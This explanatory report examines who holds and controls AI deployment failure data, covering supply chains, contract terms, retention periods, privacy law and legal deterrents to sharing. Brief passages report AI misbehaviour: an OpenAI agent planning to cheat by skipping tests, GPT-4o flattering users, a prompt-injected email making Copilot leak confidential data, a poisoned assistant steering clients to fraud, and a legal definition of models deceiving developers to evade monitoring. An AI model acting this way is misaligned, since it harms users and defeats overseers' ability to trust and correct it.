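# Who owns AI deployment failure data, and can anyone learn from it?

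## What is deployment failure data, and who holds it?

Deployment failure data is the record of what an AI system did, and in what setting, when it made an error or nearly caused harm in use. The system might be a customer-service chatbot, a police face-matching tool or a program that writes up a doctor's notes. The record also includes what the user typed or said, which version of the software was running, and what happened to people afterwards. Companies test AI systems before release, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists several things such tests can miss, including deliberate attacks and uses that nobody planned for. When a failure of that sort happens, different organisations usually hold different pieces of the evidence.

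Most deployment failure data begins as logs. A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, such as the text it received at 10:42:07 and the text it produced at 10:42:09. Logs are good evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. But they contain only what engineers set the software to store, and they last only as long as somebody keeps them.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, also accepts near misses. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report only "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues read as covering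 harm that has already happened, such as a death or a major disruption to critical infrastructure. A wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time can therefore count as an incident in one scheme and go unrecorded in another.

The root cause of a failure is the underlying reason for it, whose removal would prevent a repeat. If software writes a dose as 10 instead of 1.0, the root cause could be that it drops decimal points when it copies numbers between screens. The denominator is the number of uses against which someone counts the failures. Ten wrong doses in a thousand notes would be alarming, but ten in a hundred million might compare well with human typing. Without the denominator, no one can tell which of these a count of ten represents.

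### From the developer to the patient

An AI product usually passes through several companies before it reaches the people it affects. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A developer trains the model. A vendor adapts the model for a particular job and sells the result, typically running it on a cloud host's servers. There can be several vendors, each building on another's product. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, then uses the product in its own work. The person affected comes last and may never have heard of any of these companies. The AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider".

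Companies often occupy more than one link of the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. When the links are separate organisations, though, each knows different things. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know about their models' weak points but not how customers will use them. The organisations that use the models know their own work very well but may not know about weaknesses that someone earlier in the chain has already found, most likely because of commercial confidentiality.

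In an invented example, a hospital buys a note-writing assistant from a vendor, which built it on a language model from another company, the developer. During a consultation, the assistant records the conversation and transcribes it. The vendor's software adds its standing instructions (write a structured clinic note, list each medicine with its dose) to the transcript and sends both to the developer's model, which returns a draft. The doctor said "one milligram" of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, but the draft says 10 mg. The doctor reads the draft, misses the error and signs it, and the note goes into the patient's record. The patient takes the tablets, starts to bleed a week later and goes to the emergency department of a different hospital.

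The example is invented, but similar errors turn up readily in tests. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers the province's purchase of AI scribes, as these note-writing tools are called. Evaluators gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations. Of the 20 products later approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed and 9 fabricated information. In a separate simulation, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found 46 errors in 2,160 items of medication history, about 2%, including a 145 mg strength that the scribe recorded as 160 mg. Neither test involved real patients, so the results show that such errors are easy to produce but not how often they harm anyone.

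After the bleed, each party to the warfarin case could offer an investigator something:

| | Prompt and output | Model version | Vendor's instructions | Patient record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Yes, while it stores them | Yes, with the training history | Only as text inside the prompt | No | No |
| **Cloud host** | Stored files it has no reason to open | No | Stored files, likewise | No | No |
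| **Vendor** | Yes, plus audio and transcript until deletion | The version's name only | Yes, with past revisions | Only the note it drafted | Only if someone complains |
| **Hospital** | The draft note | No | No | Yes | Only if the patient returns or another hospital writes |
| **Patient** | No | No | No | A copy on request | Yes |

No row is complete. The patient knows about the bleed and nothing about the software; the developer has the reverse.

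Real scribes scatter their records in much the same way. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's note for hospital lawyers, one consultation can produce audio files, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs, and each raises its own questions about who can access it and how long to keep it. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade magazine, reports that the vendor holds the audio, the interim transcript, the draft and the data about the visit. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows a hospital to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. There are good privacy reasons for deleting them, but in the warfarin case that would leave the hospital with a signed note for 10 mg and no evidence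 of what the doctor said.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that uses the assistant can collect its own logs, the prompts and the documents the assistant consulted. The developer can also examine the model and its training data, and traces the behaviour to training examples that someone had corrupted. The regulator has only the harmful outputs and whatever the others hand over, and by the time it investigates, the developer has updated the model, so the system that caused the harm no longer exists in that form. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that their method is untested on a body of real investigations. The case illustrates how short-lived evidence, such as the exact text the model was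 given when it failed, is lost unless someone had already arranged to save it. Training data and the model itself last for years and often explain the most, but the developer holds them, usually out of reach of whoever was harmed first.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers the most usable list of what it would take to explain the wrong dose. The list is meant for agents, which are AI systems that act in the world through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A scribe that can look up a patient's medicines and queue a prescription is an agent, while one that only drafts text barely qualifies.

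Their approach borrows from accident investigation in aviation and other hazardous industries, where investigators look for a chain of causes. Some causes lie in how the company built the system, such as its training data or standing instructions. Others lie in the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with hostile text hidden in it. The rest are errors the agent makes during the task: it overlooks or misreads an input, chooses badly, or makes a mistake in execution. (Ezell and colleagues use this last group to sort failures and don't claim that the software thinks like a person.) To test which causes apply, an investigator needs three kinds of information.

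First, activity logs record everything that went into and came out of the system: the standing instructions, the user's request, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning if it produces any, its final output, and the times and identifiers that link the entries. Ezell and colleagues want separate logs for each component, because a product is usually a model plus a lot of ordinary software. In the warfarin case, three different faults, each with a different owner, would look identical in the signed note, but separate logs would distinguish them. If the transcript reads "10 mg", the speech recogniser mistranscribed what the doctor said. If the transcript reads "1.0 mg" and the model's output reads "10 mg", the model dropped the decimal point. If the model's output was right but the note in the patient's record is wrong, the fault is in the vendor's code or the link to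 the hospital's system.

The second kind is system documentation and access. It covers the model's exact version and settings, a log of changes between versions, and, in severe cases, access to the system so that investigators can re-run the event. If the developer replaced the model two days before the consultation, investigators would see an obvious possible cause in the change log. Because the same input can produce different outputs, they would have to re-run the transcript through the same version many times to see how often the decimal point disappears.

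The third covers which tools the agent could use and in what version, what it tried to do with them, what they returned, and any errors. If the assistant checks doses against a drug database and the database failed to respond that morning, the model's output might not show the failure.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that a circulated report include only the version, the basic facts about the tools and a redacted log, while the developer and the deployer keep the full records for investigators who ask. This works only if the records exist, and under some customers' contracts the developer stores nothing after processing.

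In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give up confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe it. Ezell and colleagues examined the incident as a case study, but without the records they could not tell whether the assistant had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. They also could not judge from the notices whether the fix was adequate.

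### Deep records, narrow view

Developers come closest to having everything on the list. They have full documentation, they can query the model directly, and when a user reports a problem with a conversation, they can often find the matching log. But Ezell and colleagues, comparing who collects what, note that each organisation's data is siloed, its analysis is mostly private, and it has little incentive to publish. A developer can study why its own model drops decimal points without learning that a competitor has already solved the same problem.

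The silo matters more because many products share a few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI insurance, reports that three developers account for over 80% of deployments. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how a flaw in one model update can spread to many products downstream. The developer is the only party that could, in principle, see the same dosing error appear in four vendors' products at once, but nobody may have told it that there was an error. In its logs, the 10 mg note looks like any other completed request. Automatic monitoring has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

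### From a record to a lesson

To learn from a failure, people need a surviving record, a known cause, comparable cases and a denominator for calculating the failure rate. The warfarin case showed how easily records are lost. Even with complete records, the cause may remain unknown. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. Despite complete access to its own system, the company could only hypothesize that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined badly. Finding a cause is harder for deployers. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a medical group reports that independent safety checks were difficult because the models are proprietary, so it had to judge the product by its output.

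Comparing cases depends on how they are described as well as how many there are. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misidentified a stop sign. A database with coarse categories could record both as collisions with similar injuries, so someone looking for braking faults couldn't tell them apart. It also isn't clear whether a flaw that causes one wrong dose in each of forty hospitals should count as one incident or forty. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

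Calculating a failure rate also requires a denominator. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed only 356 of those notes (4.7%) for errors, so any error rate must be based on those 356. The vendor supplied the figure for how much of the text physicians had edited. Only the vendor would know the total number of notes across many hospitals, and only the developer would know how many requests its model handled for all vendors. Trout and colleagues built a usage index to compare incidents with use across the whole industry, and they discuss its biases.

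### Failures inside the developer

The failures discussed so far involve products that customers use, but AI models also fail when developers test them before release or use them for their own work. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code was meant to pass. The public knows about this because researchers published it. In cases like this, the developer is also the vendor and the deployer, so one company holds the record, which is probably as complete as such records get. But there is no hospital or patient to notice the failure and complain.

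Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, a "critical safety incident" can occur without anyone being hurt. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The evidence would be in the logs of the company whose monitoring the model had evaded.

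## Does anyone own the data, and what do contracts say about it?

The hospital, the vendor and the developer in the warfarin case each hold part of the record, but none of them owns it as they would own a physical object. Most legal systems recognise no general property right in facts, and a log entry is mostly fact, such as that a certain model, given a certain text, returned "10 mg" at 10:42:09. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed a publisher to copy another company's telephone listings because copyright protects original expression, and an alphabetical list of names and numbers has none, however much work went into it. Anyone who lawfully learns that the scribe wrote 10 mg may repeat it, unless a narrower right or a promise prevents that.

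### The narrower rights

Copyright covers some of the text in a log. If a person wrote the vendor's standing instructions with a little originality, the vendor can object when a researcher publishes them in full. The vendor would have more trouble claiming copyright in the draft note, because a US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

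The European Union also has a database right, under a 1996 directive. For 15 years, a company that has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. But in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that investment in creating the data does not count towards this right. A company therefore has a weak claim to logs that its software writes as a by-product of running. It would have a better claim if it had paid people to gather and check failure reports from many hospitals.

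Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, patients can demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them and can sometimes have it erased. These rights fall well short of ownership. They cover only the patient's own data, and only while it exists, so a patient could perhaps obtain the transcript of their own consultation but not other patients' transcripts in which the same software dropped a decimal point.

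Trade-secret protection is the most useful of these rights to a company that wants to keep failures private. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016), information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 directive sets nearly the same test. The information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

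Failure data can qualify as a trade secret. The drafters of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most US states based their laws, noted that proof that a process does not work could be of great value to a competitor. A developer's file of 5,000 dosing errors sorted by cause plausibly qualifies, since a rival could use it to avoid the same mistakes. A single wrong dose is a harder case, because making it public would mostly hurt the vendor's reputation rather than give a competitor something useful. The hospital and the patient also know about the error, so it stays secret only if they have agreed not to disclose it. Trade-secret law also doesn't stop anyone from discovering the same flaw independently.

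Because these rights settle so little, control of the data depends on who holds it and what the contracts say. A vendor that holds the only copy of a transcript can usually delete it without violating anyone's property rights. A hospital that wants the transcript needs a contract, law or court order that entitles it to a copy.

### Ownership and confidentiality in the AI companies' terms

The big developers' terms on ownership seem generous. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer keeps all rights to its inputs and owns the outputs, and Anthropic transfers to the customer its "right, title and interest (if any)" in them. The "if any" is sensible because machine-written text may carry no copyright, so the clause is mainly a promise that the developer won't claim the text. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 has almost the same wording, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business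 terms*, a page that tracks changes to the contract, shows it again in the version dated January 2026. Microsoft's terms also treat what its AI services generate for a business as that customer's data.

The customer owns only a narrow set of data, though. Anthropic defines customer content as what users submit and what the model returns. That excludes most of what an investigator would want from the developer, such as the history of changes between model versions. The customer is also whoever signed the contract, which in the warfarin case is the vendor. The hospital therefore owns the draft note only if the vendor's own contract passes that right on to it.

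Confidentiality clauses in these contracts restrict the developer more than the customer. Anthropic treats customer content as the customer's confidential information. It can share the content only with employees, agents and advisers who need it, and must destroy it on request, except for backups and anything it has a legal duty to keep. If a law or court requires disclosure, Anthropic must normally notify the customer and help it narrow the request. So under these terms, a developer that spotted the same dosing error in four vendors' products could not send the transcripts to a competitor or a public database without the vendors' consent. It may have more freedom with anonymised data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows research and statistical use of such data where the customer's contract permits it.

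Contracts also limit what AI companies can learn from the data internally. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets the company use business content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on business content, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* excludes paying customers' prompts and responses from product improvement. (An API lets another company's software send requests to a model.) Hospitals and banks have good reason to insist on such terms, since they don't want patients' details or business plans to end up in a model's training data.

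Consumer terms have the opposite default. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) say the company may use people's conversations to improve its services, although they can opt out of training. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also permit training unless the user opts out, and even then the company uses conversations that the user sent as feedback or that its systems flagged for safety review. A developer can therefore learn more freely from a consumer's conversation about warfarin than from a hospital's.

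Business customers can give developers a way around these limits by reporting errors. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to use feedback, and Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years. If a doctor spotted the 10 mg and reported it, the developer could study the record for years instead of losing it within a month. This only works if someone notices the error and the vendor's software passes the report to the developer.

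### How long the records last

Unless a customer arranges otherwise, the developer's copy of an exchange typically lasts about a month. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer where the law requires it or to protect others from harm. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* specifies 55 days of retention for the Gemini API, and in 2025 Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud specified up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a much longer period for consumers who allow training.

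| Record | How long the developer or host stores it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, speech transcription | Not stored |
| OpenAI API, saved conversations and agent sessions | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic API, ordinary exchanges | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic business products, exchanges flagged as misuse | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic consumer chats, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
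| Google Gemini API | 55 days |
| Microsoft Azure (2025) | Up to 30 days |

The patient starts to bleed about a week after the consultation, when the developer's copy probably still exists. If the complaint takes six weeks to reach the vendor, OpenAI and Anthropic would have deleted their copies under their ordinary schedules, but Google would still have its copy. If the vendor used OpenAI's transcription service to turn the doctor's speech into text, OpenAI would have kept no record of that step, and only the vendor or the hospital could show whether the software had transcribed the dose wrongly.

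Developers designed these retention schedules to catch misuse. Anthropic keeps an exchange for up to two years when its classifiers flag a violation of its usage policy. If a user asks for a clinic note and the model gets the dose wrong, the exchange doesn't violate the policy, so Anthropic keeps it for the shorter period.

Under zero data retention, the developer keeps even less. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises approved API customers that it will not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing, and that its staff cannot review them. However, according to OpenAI, some features, including saved agent sessions, may still store content, and the company keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. For everything else, a copy exists only if the customer made one.

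The developers came to disagree about zero retention in 2026. In June, Anthropic began to require at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which its *Covered Models* defines as those that create elevated risk if misused. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, this requirement overrides any earlier promise of zero retention and also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks consist of many requests that look harmless individually. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success".

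OpenAI responded in August with Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert but none of the text. A few weeks later Anthropic loosened its 30-day retention rule. According to Anthropic's page, the rule remains the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use zero retention while the company introduces a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's cloud. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presents this as a reversal, which is a larger change than Anthropic describes.

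Both designs leave more of the evidence with the customer. If an agent built on one of these models goes wrong, the model's developer may have to ask the customer for the record before it can investigate its own product. Both companies keep some control. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it gives written notice. Its staff can also review content that its classifiers flag when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

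### Publishing tests

A hospital or researcher can also produce failure data by testing a product. The prohibited uses listed in Anthropic's commercial terms include building competing products and reverse engineering, but not publishing test results. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers from bypassing safety measures, which could apply to a researcher who tries to show that the measures fail. It also requires written permission for any public statement about the customer's relationship with OpenAI. On a natural reading, a hospital could still publish its AI scribe's error rate, though a cautious lawyer might want to check before the hospital named the underlying model.

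Consumer terms give the companies more room to object. OpenAI bars people from extracting outputs automatically, which is how researchers usually run large tests. Anthropic prohibits conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Anthropic could stretch that clause to cover an embarrassing but accurate test, though the wording alone is not evidence that it has.

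The clearest restriction applied to unfinished products. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, required customers to get written permission before disclosing any generated output to a third party. For finished services, Google Cloud's terms in 2024 let customers publish benchmark results if they included enough information for others to repeat the test, a condition that arguably improves the evidence.

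### Three earlier disputes

American hospitals have had a similar problem with electronic health-record software. Many contracts restricted what a hospital could disclose about the product, including screenshots of faulty or confusing screens. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts covering six of the largest vendors, and all but one had clauses that could keep large amounts of information from the public. Vendors said they were protecting intellectual property. A screenshot does reveal a design to competitors, but it is also often the quickest way to show another hospital how a doctor came to pick the wrong dose.

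Congress addressed the problem in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a 2020 federal rule filled in the details. Companies that sell federally certified health-record software may no longer prohibit customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experiences with it, among other subjects. They cannot place any restriction on reporting hazards to government agencies or patient safety organisations, and they cannot enforce older clauses that conflict with the rule. They can still forbid people to alter screenshots and limit how many they share to the number needed to make their point. The rule allows hospitals to speak but doesn't require anyone to, and it doesn't cover a scribe vendor with no certified product.

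ShotSpotter's contracts went further, giving the company ownership of its gunfire-alert data and giving the city a licence to use it. The company, now called SoundThinking, places microphones around a city and alerts police to sounds that its software and staff identify as gunfire. It regarded the data as proprietary and commercially valuable, and encouraged police departments to resist public-records requests for it.

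The ownership clause controlled less than it seemed to, because the cities had their own records. In 2021 Chicago's Inspector General compared 50,176 alerts from the city's dispatch data with police records and found that officers had documented evidence of a gun-related offence in 9.1% of cases. The remaining alerts weren't necessarily false, since somebody can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. Chicago later published alerts on its open-data website, and it stopped using the system in 2024. The city's records of alerts and their outcomes were enough to measure what the product achieved, but not to explain why the software misclassified a particular sound.

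Axon, which makes body cameras, sells police forces a product called Draft One that writes reports from the cameras' audio. An officer edits the draft and signs it. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that the product did not save the AI's original draft. The question of who owned that record therefore hardly arose. If a report contained a false statement, nobody could later tell from the text whether the software or the officer had introduced it. An Axon product manager had explained that the company did this deliberately, to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". Axon pointed out that the recording survives and that the system logs each use of the tool. Those records help, but they don't show what the officer changed.

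California closed this gap for its police in October 2025 with a law called SB 524. Since January 2026, the law has required forces that use AI to write reports to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, disclose the use of AI, and record which footage the software used.

### The right of access in the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, even when the manufacturer holds it. Connected products, such as cars, infusion pumps and factory robots, collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. The right also covers the software services these products depend on, and virtual assistants when they interact with such a product. A hospital that owns or rents a pump can demand the pump's data free of charge, in a machine-readable form and with the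 metadata needed to interpret it. It can also direct the manufacturer to send the data to a third party, such as a repair firm or a safety researcher. The manufacturer cannot use the EU's database right to block access.

To protect trade secrets, the manufacturer must first identify which data are secret and agree on protective measures with the user, such as a confidentiality agreement or restricted access. If they can't agree, or the user breaks the agreement, the manufacturer can withhold those data. Even with measures in place, it can refuse in exceptional circumstances if it shows that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. It must give written reasons for a refusal and notify the national authority, and the user can challenge the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed also allowing refusal where secrets might leak to countries with weaker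 protection.

For AI failures, the main limitation is what counts as product data. The Act's recitals exclude information that a company infers from raw data through substantial further investment, such as in proprietary algorithms. A hospital could obtain the pump's record of delivered doses, but perhaps not the intermediate results of a model that recommended them. The warfarin scribe runs on an ordinary computer, so it probably isn't a connected product. Its hospital might obtain more data under a separate part of the Act, which lets customers leaving a cloud service take their inputs, outputs and related metadata. That part also excludes the provider's trade secrets, and it cannot restore data the vendor has already deleted.

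### What public buyers can demand

Public bodies buy on a large scale, and many have transparency duties that private buyers lack. Developers already adapt their terms for public buyers. In its terms for US government customers, Google acknowledges that the buyer may have to comply with freedom-of-information or open-records laws. Anthropic's equivalent terms keep the ordinary wording on ownership of inputs and outputs, so an agency that wants more than that must negotiate for it.

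In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies to settle data ownership in AI contracts and to stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without explicit consent. An EU-backed group of procurement specialists publishes model contract clauses that cover logging and audits. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, offers American local governments template contract language and a fact sheet for vendors to complete.

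A hospital buying a scribe should first ask for records to be kept longer. The contract could require the vendor to keep the audio, the transcript, the model's raw output and the version identifier for, say, six months, and to suspend deletion once anyone reports an error. Recordings of consultations are sensitive, so keeping them longer creates a privacy risk. Encrypting them under the hospital's control, as some developers now offer for monitoring data, would reduce that risk but not remove it. The vendor would also need matching terms from its developer, since it can't hand over a record that the developer deleted after 30 days. Records also have to be exported before the contract ends. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, commits it to deleting customer content within 30 days of termination, with a few exceptions.

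The hospital could also ask for a monthly count of notes, so it can calculate a failure rate, and for permission to disclose faults, modeled on the 2020 health-record rule. Large health systems and national governments can probably win such terms, but a small clinic that clicks "I agree" on a standard form can't. Even a good contract binds only the parties that signed it. If forty hospitals each had six months of logs, they could compare them only if their contracts allowed it.

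## What discourages a company from sharing its failures?

Even if contracts let all forty hospitals compare their scribe logs, and the vendor and the developer agreed to take part, any of them might still prefer not to share. The logs contain patients' medical details, a written account of the error could help somebody sue, and the first company to publish might look worse than its competitors. Some companies also worry about competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other.

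### Privacy law

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets a hospital use patient records to review its own quality of care, share them with a vendor working for it under suitable privacy terms, and report them to a public health authority with the legal power to collect them. The hospital generally can't send identifiable records to another vendor's engineers or to a public database of AI failures unless the patient authorises it.

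These limits no longer apply once the hospital has de-identified the records. It can do this by deleting 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers and any date about the patient more precise than a year, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have a statistical expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal ground for sharing personal data and a further one for health data. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, but data is anonymous only if no means that someone is reasonably likely to use would identify the person. A hospital that replaces names with codes but keeps the key still holds personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to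 identify anyone. That helps a researcher who receives coded transcripts, though the hospital that sends them must still comply with the regulation.

Chat text is especially hard to de-identify. A program can delete the column of names from a database, but identifying details can appear anywhere in a conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and mentions that she is the only vet on a small island and has a new heart valve. Her neighbours would recognise her without her name. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from hers. Software can now do some of this work. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that language models could infer details such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments with up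 to 85% accuracy.

Redaction can also remove the evidence of a failure. The warfarin transcript would still be useful without the patient's name, because the fault is in "1.0 mg". But if a scribe files a note under the wrong patient or confuses the dates of two operations, redacting the names and dates hides the error.

### Publishing patterns instead of conversations

A developer can keep the conversations private and publish only the patterns in them. Anthropic described a system for this in *Clio* (2024). A language model records a few attributes of each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. The software then converts the topic descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and groups nearby ones into clusters. It arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance"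 and work down to requests for help with a dark comedy.

Several layers of protection are meant to keep personal details out of the results. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains, the model is told to omit such details when it records the attributes. The system discards clusters with few users or conversations (fewer than 50, for example), and a model then grades each remaining summary for privacy from 1 to 5. Two of these layers depend on a model's judgement, which can fail, and *CLIOPATRA* is about how to extract private information from the output despite these protections. In 2025 Google researchers proposed an alternative called Urania, which uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. The noise this requires tends to blur the detail.

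The most useful thing such a system could add to failure data is a denominator, such as an estimate of how many of the conversations Anthropic analysed were requests for clinic notes. Finding the faulty notes would be much harder, because a note with the wrong dose has the same topic as a correct one and would land in the same cluster unless the system also recorded whether the user had complained. Even then, if the decimal point disappeared once in each of forty hospitals, the system would discard the resulting cluster of forty conversations because it fell below a threshold of 50. A larger cluster would be kept, but its summary wouldn't contain the text an investigator needs to find the cause.

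### What a candid report gives a plaintiff

A report that would help other developers would often help a plaintiff too. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Suppose the developer of the note-writing model reported in March that the model sometimes dropped decimal points, and the patient took the tenfold dose in June. To prove negligence, the patient's lawyer would want to show that the company knew about the danger and did too little. The March report would be the best evidence of what it knew.

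Under US evidence law, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after the harm as proof of negligence, so a developer can fix its model without admitting fault. But many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

People disagree about how much reporting adds to a company's legal risk. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who warned that companies could face lawsuits based on what they had been required to report. It also quotes Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, who argued that taking part in shared reporting could help a company prove it had been careful, particularly if it had learned from other companies' incidents. Much depends on what companies do after a report. A developer that reports the decimal fault and fixes it within a week can make a good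 case to a jury. It would have a very weak case if it reported the fault and did nothing, as would a competitor that read the report and ignored it.

### Why breach investigators stopped writing things down

The best evidence of how fear of lawsuits affects investigations comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others about what happens after hackers break into a company. The company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators.

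The main reason for this arrangement is privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain communications or reports out of court. In the US, it protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice, and it can extend to experts who help the lawyer give that advice. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can often obtain the raw logs, but the company hopes to protect the expert's explanation of them.

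A 2020 ruling made that protection much less certain. In 2019, hackers stole data on 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the theft, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report included a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of steps to take. When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give them the report. The court found that the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. It also noted that the bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had circulated the report to technical and management employees.

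Under the ruling, a company weakens its claim to keep a report out of court when it lets more people use the report to improve its systems, because the report then looks more like an ordinary business document.

Many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports. All 23 lawyers in the study by Schwarcz and colleagues said they didn't always encourage one, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

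Lawyers also edit the reports that do get written. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted to leave out recommendations, because if a report lists nine fixes and the client makes only three, a plaintiff in a later case can ask about the other six. The lawyers were more willing to commission a full report when the company's security had been good or a lawsuit seemed unlikely. As a result, the worst failures are the least likely to be explained in writing.

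This makes it harder even for the hacked company to learn. Its technical staff may have no document to consult a year later, and investigators complained that lawyers garbled technical advice when they passed it on. Lawyers also often refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators and the police, to avoid losing privilege.

Some lawyers defended these practices. Many thought spoken briefings were enough, and some dismissed investigators' recommendations as boilerplate designed to sell more services. The study relies on what people said they did. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were also especially likely to forbid reports, so the "about half" figure depends partly on whom the researchers interviewed. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds data on the business ties between insurers, law firms and investigators, but it isn't an independent check because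 its team and interviews overlap with those of the first study.

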